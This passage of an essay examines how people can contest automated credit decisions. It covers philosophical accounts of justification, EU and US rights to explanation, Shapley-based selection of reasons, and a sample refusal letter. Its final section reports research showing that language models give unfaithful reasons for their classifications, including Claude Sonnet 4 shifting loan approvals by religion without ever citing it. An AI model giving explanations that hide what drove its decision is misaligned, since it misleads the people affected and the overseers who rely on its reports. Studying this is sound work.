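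Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish epistemic justification, which depends on whether a model's output is reliable, from moral justification, which covers fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. The two overlap because an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat some people unfairly. The usual evidence of reliability is the model's error on test cases kept out of training. This error can be measured without looking inside the model, but it is a good guide only if the test is large enough and future cases resemble the tested ones. Few applicants could assess reliability themselves, so Huang and Grote assign the task to experts and say that the public should receive assurance that the experts have done it.

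A reliable model can still predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a measure of health needs. A sick person who cannot get treatment has low costs, so a model could predict costs accurately and still give her low priority.

The lender also needs to justify its error rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of borrowers with both a missed payment and high credit use default. Suppose also that each default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan. Lending is then profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, because at 80% the earnings from four repaid loans cancel the loss from one default. Refusing these borrowers makes financial sense, but 70 of every 100 would have repaid. Better measurement won't settle the moral question of whether the lender may turn away those 70 people to avoid 30 defaults.

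Huang and Grote apply the term "justification" only to using a model on everyone, though they note that another philosopher, Dishaw, thinks it must include the reasons for the particular decision. The applicant has good reason to want both the model and the decision justified. A lender could have an excellent case for using its model and still refuse her because a clerk made a mistake.

### A true explanation of a wrong refusal

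Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. The model received A = B = C = 1 and computed a score of 4. The Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 from the all-zero baseline are still correct, and so is the finding that A and B were enough for the refusal. These are facts about what the model did with the file. But the applicant's true value for A is 0, so her score should have been

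r = 3 × 0 × 1 + 1 = 1

and the lender should have granted the loan. A mistake in the file is a ground for reversal only if correcting it changes the decision, so a wrongly recorded move would not have been enough.

The lender might advise her to reduce her credit use. The advice would work, but she would be paying down debt to make up for a clerk's mistake. Huang and Grote separate recourse from contesting for this reason. Recourse concerns a future decision and assumes the present one is sound, whereas contesting challenges a past decision that the person believes is wrong. She has to find the error herself, and the lender may prefer that she not find it, whereas the developers have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they define contestability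 by the lower standard.

A counterfactual explanation does not always expose a clerk's mistake. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the bank tells her what ratio she would have needed, she can calculate that hers was already low enough. If it mentions only some other feature, she learns nothing about the error. The invented applicant also learns nothing about such an error if the lender mentions only her credit use. Showing people their records and asking them to check for mistakes would be simpler and more reliable.

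### Errors in similar cases

Selbst and Barocas suggested that explanations help people contest decisions by revealing conflicts with their intuitions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how far such a conflict can take someone. They ask what should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards, and they compare three decisions about the same person:

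- The normatively correct decision is to lend if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if her true features give her a chance of repayment above the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is to lend if the model's estimate of that chance, calculated from the features on file, is above the threshold.

With a threshold of 80%, refusing someone whose true features give her a 70% chance is epistemically correct. If she would have repaid, it is also normatively incorrect. ("Normative" refers here to the aim the lender has adopted, which need not be a good one.)

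The researchers arrange the possible complaints in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Further facts about her that outweigh those on file |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warrant a loan | A correction to her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
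| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a sound intuition |

One common intuition, the continuity rule, is that people with very similar features should get the same decision. A counterfactual describes someone very similar who gets the opposite one. In a test on German credit data, a model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more money should make anyone a better risk. (The researchers had left this model free to overfit. It was right about 68% of test cases, and accepting everyone would have been right about 70%.)

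Their continuity theorem states that if the applicant and her counterfactual are less than a chosen distance ε apart, and the correct decision is the same for both, then the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision somewhere within ε of her. This is because the model gives the two cases different decisions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

When a model refuses one applicant and accepts a similar one, its mistake may be the acceptance. In a slightly adjusted version of the researchers' counterexample, a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals the true chance of repayment, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. For x below 0.5, the model estimates the chance as 2x. It therefore refuses an applicant at x = 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but accepts one at x = 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The lender should have refused both, so the mistaken acceptance of the second applicant gives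 the first no claim to a loan.

The rule also has exceptions. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because they differ in legal capacity, even if they are alike in every other way.

LIME can show that a model breaks the monotonicity rule, for example that a higher income should never lower the chance of approval if everything else is equal. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient and its linear formula fits the model closely enough, some estimate nearby must be wrong, but the decisions may still all be correct. Suppose that for x of 0.5 or more, the model in the counterexample estimates the chance as 2 − 2x, so the estimate falls as the true chance rises. At x = 0.6 the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6, but lending is still correct, as it is for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

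An anchor can conflict with an intuition about sufficient reasons, such as the rule that large savings are enough for a loan. If the model refuses nearly everyone who satisfies the anchor, and enough of these people have large savings, then by that rule it must be wrong about some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this doesn't show whether the applicant's own refusal is wrong. They are right when the rule covers people near her but not her, as in their counterexample. If the rule is correct and she has large savings too, the refusal is wrong, but she could have worked that out without an anchor. Her difficulty is finding a rule without exceptions, since even a very high salary may not be enough for someone with heavy debts.

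### Evidence that supports reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence about the applicant's own case. Proof that one of her features is incorrect is the most straightforward. If the model is epistemically correct, and her true features lead to a different decision from the ones on file, the actual decision is epistemically incorrect. The lender could deny that the model is correct only by doubting its own system. In the case of the wrongly recorded payment, the model may be right about every possible applicant, so searching for its errors would waste time. The researchers recommend letting people see the data held about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

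Predictive multiplicity is also evidence that a decision may be wrong. Suppose again that eleven of twenty equally good models refuse an applicant. Eleven models are wrong if she should get the loan, and nine are wrong if she should not. If these shares are typical of the lender's training process, a model drawn at random from that process has at least a 45% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, this minimum is the smaller of the two shares. The argument assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

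However, this does not mean that the refusal has a 45% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the nine models that would lend are wrong and the lender's model is right. An even split is a strong reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to grant the loan outright.

The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model didn't use that would change the decision. A student whom a program flags for cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model would have classified him as low risk if he were not vegan. The likely reason is that vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that his thalassemia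 is worth bringing up, though it doesn't prove the model wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision-makers should admit such evidence because beliefs should take account of everything known. They support this with a theorem that, if the probabilities are exact, using more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for thresholds in general.

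Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, judged by the usual features. A lender with a threshold of 80% accepts them all and makes 30 mistakes. Further evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The lender accepts the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid, so it now makes 80 mistakes. But the lender counts a default as four times as costly as losing a good customer, so its losses, measured in lost good customers, fall from 30 × 4 = 120 to 5 × 4 + 75 = 95. The argument for using all the evidence therefore holds if the lender counts the cost of its mistakes instead of their number, although the 75 refused applicants who would have repaid are worse off.

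A lender rarely has data on how a new fact affects repayment, so the applicant has to argue that it matters. The outcome may depend on negotiation.

### Contesting the grounds of a decision

We have so far accepted the lender's standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside decisions that meet those standards but are unjust, for example because past discrimination shaped the data. In these cases a counterfactual can be evidence about the person's own decision, because the complaint is about the reasons for the decision, not its accuracy.

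Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has the beginning of a case for reversing the decision. He still has to show that his illness lowered the result and did not affect his ability to do the work. If an applicant would have got an interview had their race been different, that alone might be enough.

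The lender or employer is unlikely to volunteer the counterfactual needed to support a charge of discrimination, because such a charge usually concerns features people can't change, while recourse requires ones they can. Discrimination may also appear only when several features are changed together. A program might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three yes-or-no features there are seven combinations of changes to try, and with ten there are 1,023.

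Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of tests would need a limit, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information. The process would be expensive, and Huang and Grote do not say how much expense is reasonable.

### A right to explanation

The proposal to provide case workers comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who defends a right to explanation. As Huang and Grote present her view, this right is based on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. To pursue their goals, people need to understand the rules that institutions apply to them and be able to contest decisions made under those rules.

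Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. It may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference in a complex model's decision, and for some purposes knowing this would not be enough. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her for lacking a long loan history may want to know whether loan history matters as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth. Taylor thinks the applicant is asking for a reason, which a program does not have. Explanations would also require companies to disclose far more than anyone ever expected of bank managers. Taylor therefore suggests evaluating outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

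The lender does have reasons, however, since people there chose the label and the features. Taylor allows that a program might have reasons by proxy in this way, but points out that organisations usually keep them secret. The law could require them to disclose their reasons. Outcomes are also a poor guide to individual mistakes. Default rates for thousands of borrowers would be almost the same whether or not the applicant's file contained someone else's missed payment.

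Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to current methods more than to the goal. They argue that LIME and SHAP give reasons after the fact that may not be the actual reasons for a decision. They compare this to a court clerk who notices that everyone granted parole that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells a prisoner he was denied parole because he lacked one, though the judge may never have considered diplomas.

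The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that the actual reasons for a decision matter less than legitimate ones, so a bank need only give an acceptable reason that fits the facts. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a racist judge who cites a lack of remorse whenever she gives a Black defendant a harsh sentence, but never applies that standard to white defendants. Each stated reason would be acceptable by itself, but the sentencing as a whole would be unjust. They accept that judges cannot always know their own motives, but argue that developers can build readable models whose grounds anyone can check. They would use such models where possible but not require them everywhere. Like Rudin's argument for readable models, their criticism has less force against sufficient sets.

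*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that an explanation can often omit the mechanism if it is brief and predicts the model's behaviour. Residents who want to assess a council's ban on tall buildings need to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. Similarly, someone who learns that a risk tool associates Hispanic heritage with crime can challenge its score without knowing any of the model's weights. Such an explanation gives people who know the relevant standards what they need to judge the decision, though Zerilli does not claim that it justifies the decision.

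Accurately predicting a classifier's decisions is a weaker test of an explanation when features are correlated. At the lender where missed payments and high credit use always occur together, explanations based on either feature predict the decisions equally well, even if the law forbids using one of them.

Others want the whole system justified to the public. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what they must change to keep their child. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the program told them to move house and they could not see why. The instructions would give them a way to keep their child but also give the state power over their lives. Publishing technical details would mostly empower experts. Pamuk wants officials to explain how a system distributes benefits and burdens, and to defend that distribution by standards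 that citizens have settled politically. This would help the public decide whether to keep the program, but parents with a false report in their file would also need a way to correct it.

Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that lenders should give customers a legal justification instead of technical output. The justification would state the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue from them to the decision. Judges, similarly, are not expected to explain their rulings with a record of their brain activity. A Polish court also may not simply report that an expert has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. In studies he cites, including his own, lawyers found the output of explanation methods unlike what they were used to.

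As the example of the racist judge shows, a well-argued justification can be a pretext. The lender can reduce that risk by citing only grounds that the model used. For the invented applicant, it would cite the missed payment and high credit use, the 30% default rate among such borrowers, and its policy of lending only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, but it would not cite her move. It would also ask her to check the record, and she could reply that the missed payment was not hers.

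## Writing the reasons sent to the person affected

A lender with good reasons to refuse an applicant still has to decide what to write to them. In credit, the law settles part of this. As of December 2026, applicants in the European Union have several overlapping rights to an explanation, and American lenders must state their principal reasons.

### The case of CK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases she can also give her own view, contest the result and have a human review the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these rights amounted to a right to an explanation.

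The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone company's refusal to give a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more. It had given CK a score and said that certain social and demographic data about her had equal weight in it. In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not let her work out how the firm had reached the score.

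That decision became final, but the firm disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answers. The court wanted such a check because CK's credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, yet the actual profile had cost her the contract.

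In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The firm must briefly and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A firm also cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

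The Court of Justice left the exact form of the explanation to the Vienna court. It suggested that telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, so a counterfactual explanation might suffice. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. If the firm's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it must explain the difference.

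The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when that would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. CK can expect an intelligible account, but she might not receive the formula or other people's scores. Without them, she has little way to check whether the account accurately describes the model. An authority or court with the expertise could check it for her.

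If a counterfactual mentioned only the invented applicant's credit use, she would not learn that the firm also used the missed payment on her file. The letter would have to mention that payment too, because people must be able to tell which of their data the firm used.

### Two newer EU rights

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer takes the final decision. The new Consumer Credit Directive largely removes that argument for consumer loans. Under Article 18(8), as Global Relay summarises it, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. She can also obtain a comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of how the processing works, give her own view, and ask the lender to review the assessment. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos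 del consumidor*, sees merit in these safeguards but doubts they will help consumers much.

The directive applies from 20 November 2026. Its text, which Lawplayer reproduces, excludes credit agreements that already existed on that date, except for some provisions on open-ended credit. The exclusion doesn't affect someone whose application a lender refuses in December 2026, because she has no existing agreement.

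Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a third right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions are not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

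Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for these systems from that date to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the act's general starting date did not change.

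Applicants may not yet be able to use the right in Article 86, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will take practical effect in line with the December 2027 date for those rules. The amended act also exempts operators of systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities. A bank that keeps its 2026 model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to it.

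Even then, Article 86 may add little for ordinary consumer loans, because it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR explanation does. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats Article 18(8) as the central provision for credit scoring. Article 86 might still help someone whom neither of the other laws protects, such as a self-employed person whose application for a business loan is rejected by a loan officer because of a score.

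BEUC wants official guidelines under which organisations would explain such decisions without being asked. An organisation that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why.

### American adverse action notices

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to state their reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the requirement, a lender must disclose its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice.

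The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of Regulation B, as described by Shanklin and colleagues, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

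Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons. In the interpretation's two examples, a lender cites the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using the average either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. Both methods require each factor to have its own score, as on a scorecard that adds up points. The invented credit model has no separate score for a missed payment, because 3AB also depends on credit use, so its lender needs another method.

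In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remained, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. In April 2026 the CFPB also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which had allowed challenges to practices that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The new rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

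According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their applications. The theory behind the first purpose is that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to use forbidden ones. A notice that cites a harmless factor instead of the real one serves neither purpose.

An accurate notice can still hide a problem with the factor it cites. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. An applicant told that her rental history was too short could not tell from the notice that it might be such a proxy. The article also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks,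 is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The warning and the framework are supervisory measures and do not change Regulation B. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, PYMNTS notes, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to dispute an error.

Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data that AI used to deny her a loan, and give her a way to correct mistakes. The invented applicant would then see the missed payment even if the lender's notice left it out.

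### Features, structure or justification

| Law | What the applicant can learn | Questions it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which data the lender used, and how | Features and, in outline, structure |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The basis of the assessment and how the processing works | Features and, in outline, structure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Features and possibly justification |
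| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The principal reasons | Features |
| Colorado's amended law | The data used and an explanation of the decision | Features |

The GDPR requires a little explanation of a model's structure, because "procedure and principles" plausibly includes how the model combines the data. A European lender using the credit model should say that a missed payment and high credit use count only when they occur together, while an American lender could simply list the two factors.

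None of these rights clearly covers why training gave the model its structure. The Vienna court had asked whether a firm must disclose where its parameters and input variables come from, and the court in Luxembourg did not include such a duty in its answer. The invented applicant could therefore receive a lawful letter without ever learning that the model's weight on recent moves came from 64 badly collected records.

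The laws also don't require the letter to show that the refusal was a good decision, as Górski would like lenders to do. The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 might include the lender's policy as well as its model's output, but the text is unclear. Apart from that possible requirement, the letter gives the applicant material for an objection, which the two European rights that cover credit also let her make to a person.

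### A bank's method of choosing reasons

A model may use hundreds of features, and a letter has room for a few reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, proposed a way to choose them, and the bank later filed a patent application. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct the procedure:

1. The lender groups related features into factors. Several measures of credit history may form one factor.
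2. It chooses a reference, which is the profile of an applicant it would approve.
3. It converts the predicted probability of default, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A higher number means a riskier application.
4. With the reference as the baseline, it calculates each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds, called B-Shap (short for baseline Shapley).
5. It lists the k factors with the largest values.

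Taking the k largest values produces the notice with the highest mean contribution, (1/k) Σ φ, where the sum runs over the factors the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues prove that ranking notices by this mean gives exactly the same order as a test of faithfulness that replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, then correlates the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors in each group. By using this procedure, the bank therefore adopts a particular definition of a faithful notice, which it has to be able to defend.

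### Choosing the reference

Shanklin and colleagues find good legal support for comparing a refused applicant with an approved reference close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the official examples compares her with people who only just passed. She also needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with an ideal customer won't show her that. The bank's procedure permits a reference near the passing score, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

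In the invented lender's population, that profile has no missed payment, no high credit use and no recent move, so it is the all-zero baseline. The applicants who only just qualify have a score of 1, and all of them have recently moved. The refused applicant has a score of 4, and the contributions for that applicant depend heavily on which reference is used.

| Reference | Reference score | Missed payment | High credit use | Recent move |
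|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems and no move | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Recent move only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Missed payment and recent move | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| High credit use and recent move | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over approved applicants who score 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The move contributes nothing when the reference profile scores 1, because that profile includes a move too. But relying on one profile near the threshold can hide a reason. Two approved profiles each differ from the applicant in only one feature, and comparing her with either one assigns all 3 points to that feature. If the lender picked the profile that also has a missed payment, the letter would list only her credit use as a reason. If the missed payment on her record belonged to another customer with the same name, she might never learn of the error.

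Averaging avoids this. Among the invented lender's past applicants with a score of 1, four-ninths have neither problem, one-ninth have only a missed payment, and four-ninths have only high credit use. The average contribution of the missed payment is 4/9 × 1.5 + 1/9 × 0 + 4/9 × 3 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for high credit use, so both reasons stay in the letter.

### Ranking and merging reasons

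The law gives less guidance on joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Overdue payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each feature in the pair, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the overdue payments and the inquiries.

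Suppose the lender approves anyone whose log-odds are no more than 6 above the reference. This applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting her credit use alone would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan, and so would a longer credit history. Clearing only the overdue payments would leave her at 6.5, and removing only the inquiries would leave her at 7. The notice would name the overdue payments and the inquiries, although neither change alone would reverse the refusal, and would omit her credit use and credit history. If the record of her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

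Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but, like occlusion, it can miss both factors when either is enough for a penalty. Regulation B doesn't say how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. I don't expect a single ranking to work for every model. A cautious lender could rank by B-Shap, then rerun the model with each unlisted factor corrected, and then with each pair. The lender could then consider adding any factor or pair whose correction would have reversed the refusal.

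Merging features can change the ranking as well. If the short history and high credit use are treated as one factor, that factor gets all 4 points and comes first. Merging is more clearly justified when several features measure the same thing. Suppose three measures of late payment contribute 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and high credit use contributes 1. Credit use comes first if each feature is ranked separately. But if the effects add up, late payment as a whole contributes 2.1 and should come first.

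American law requires specific reasons, and a label that combines several features, such as "credit history", might not tell the applicant what to check. The lender should also decide how to group features before it sees any results. Otherwise it could split an embarrassing factor into pieces that are each too small to appear on the list of reasons.

### A letter to the invented applicant

The chosen reasons should be written in ordinary words. For example, "Utilisation: 0.91" can become "You are using 91% of the credit available to you." The letter should also describe the record without asserting that it is correct. "Our records show a missed payment" leaves more room for the person to correct an error than "You missed a payment." Before sending the letter, someone at the lender should check the entries behind the main reasons against their source, because mistakes there are the most likely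 to have changed the outcome.

Here is a draft for the invented applicant. It is a sketch, not a legal form, and only a test with readers could show whether real applicants would understand it.

> We have refused your application for a loan. A computer program calculated a risk score from three pieces of information about you, and we refused the loan because the score was too high. No member of staff took part in the decision. Our records show a missed payment, high use of the credit available to you, and a recent move. The main reasons for the refusal are the missed payment and the high use of credit, which count towards a refusal only when both are true. If either had not been true, we would have granted the loan. Your move raised your score, but we would have refused the loan without it. The information about the missed payment and your use of credit came from Example Credit Bureau. Please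 check that it is correct. If any of it is wrong, for instance because the missed payment was another customer's, tell us and send any evidence you have. We will correct it and decide again. You can also ask a member of staff to explain the decision, tell us about anything the program did not consider, and ask us to review the refusal. Our address and telephone number are at the top of this letter.

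An American lender could leave out most of the second paragraph after its first sentence. It could also add its justification, citing its lending policy and the default rate among borrowers with both problems. That would give the applicant more to dispute, which may be why a lender would prefer to omit it.

The letter lists the move among the data but not among the reasons. A lender that always sends three reasons and uses the all-zero reference would list "recent move" third. The model did score the move, but the lender would have refused the applicant even without it. If she believed the notice, she might wait until her move no longer counted as recent, then apply again and get the same answer, with the other customer's missed payment still in her file.

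## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its own classification

A lender could also use a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, for both the decision and the letter. To classify with one, a developer writes a prompt containing the case, the permitted labels and an instruction, such as to label a customer's message as a complaint, a question or spam. The prompt may also include a few labelled examples, and many models accept pictures as well as text. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the developer either takes the label it writes or compares the probabilities of the permitted labels. If these are 0.06 for "spam" and 0.02 for each of the others, dividing each by their sum gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

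The prompt that asks a language model for a label can also ask for its reasons. The model gives them in ordinary words, and the lender needs no attribution method or access to the model's internals to get them. But the model produces reasons as it produces any other text, by predicting a continuation, and nothing in that process ensures that they describe how it arrived at the label.

### Reasons before and after the label

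Reasons that a model writes after the label cannot have caused it, although they may describe its causes correctly. Reasons written first, often called a chain of thought, become part of the text from which the model predicts the label, so they can affect it. They may have no effect if the case alone determines the label. Even when they do affect the label, something they don't mention may have influenced them. For example, an applicant's name might lead a model to write harsher reasons, which then lead it to refuse the application.

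Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two ways a model's reasons can be faithful. Reasons are causally faithful if the label depends on them, which is possible only when the model gives them before the label. They are explanatorily faithful if they reflect how the model decided, which is possible in either order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes systems trained to produce labels and reasons together, which can make them more consistent with each other.

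Suppose the invented lender gives a language model the applicant's file as text. The model refuses her the loan and writes that a missed payment and high credit use together make default likely. This explanation justifies the refusal well, because 30% of such borrowers default. But when the lender deletes the sentence about her recent move, the model grants the loan, so the explanation left out a fact the refusal depended on. A second model also refuses her but gives her recent move as the reason, and it too grants the loan once that sentence is deleted. Its explanation is true of the model but justifies the refusal poorly, because the link between moving and default came from 64 badly collected records. Someone who read only the two explanations would probably prefer the first.

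### Explaining while classifying images

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models classify less accurately when they must also explain. In each trial, a model saw one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes, then classified a new picture. The pictures showed everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. The researchers ran the same trials with five demands, the last of which was to write definitions in description logic, a formal language that a computer can check.

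| What the model had to write | Accuracy, all four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Label and short explanation | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Label and list of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Label and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Label and description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Average accuracy fell at every step, but five-sixths of the total fall came from Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model with about 9 billion parameters. The average for the other three models fell by less than a point, and it was slightly higher with a short explanation than without one. The title therefore overstates these results, since giving reasons in plain words barely reduced accuracy and formal notation was a serious problem for only one model.

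A separate language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Logical coherence averaged 4.84 for short explanations and 2.97 for those in description logic. Labels were more often correct when the explanation identified what distinguished the chosen class from the others. The rank correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 for the first three kinds of explanation and 0.21 for description logic.

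This judge could check whether a flower had the petals described, but not whether the classifier had used them. A model might recognise the flower from its leaves and then describe the petals correctly. The scores measure how well the text supports the label. Testing whether the text describes how the model reached its decision requires a different kind of experiment.

### Changing the facts of the case

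If the missed payment is given as the decisive reason in the model's explanation, the lender can remove the missed payment from the file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the missed payment was not necessary for it, though it may have been one of two grounds that were each enough. The lender can also change facts that aren't in the explanation, which can reveal whether any that affected the decision were left out.

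*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that influenced seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions but were usually missing from the models' stated reasons. A language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote pairs of cases that differed in one factor. The researchers looked for factors that shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and discarded any that appeared in the reasons for over 30% of the decisions that flipped.

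Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as disqualifying and the other as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared in its stated reasons for only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

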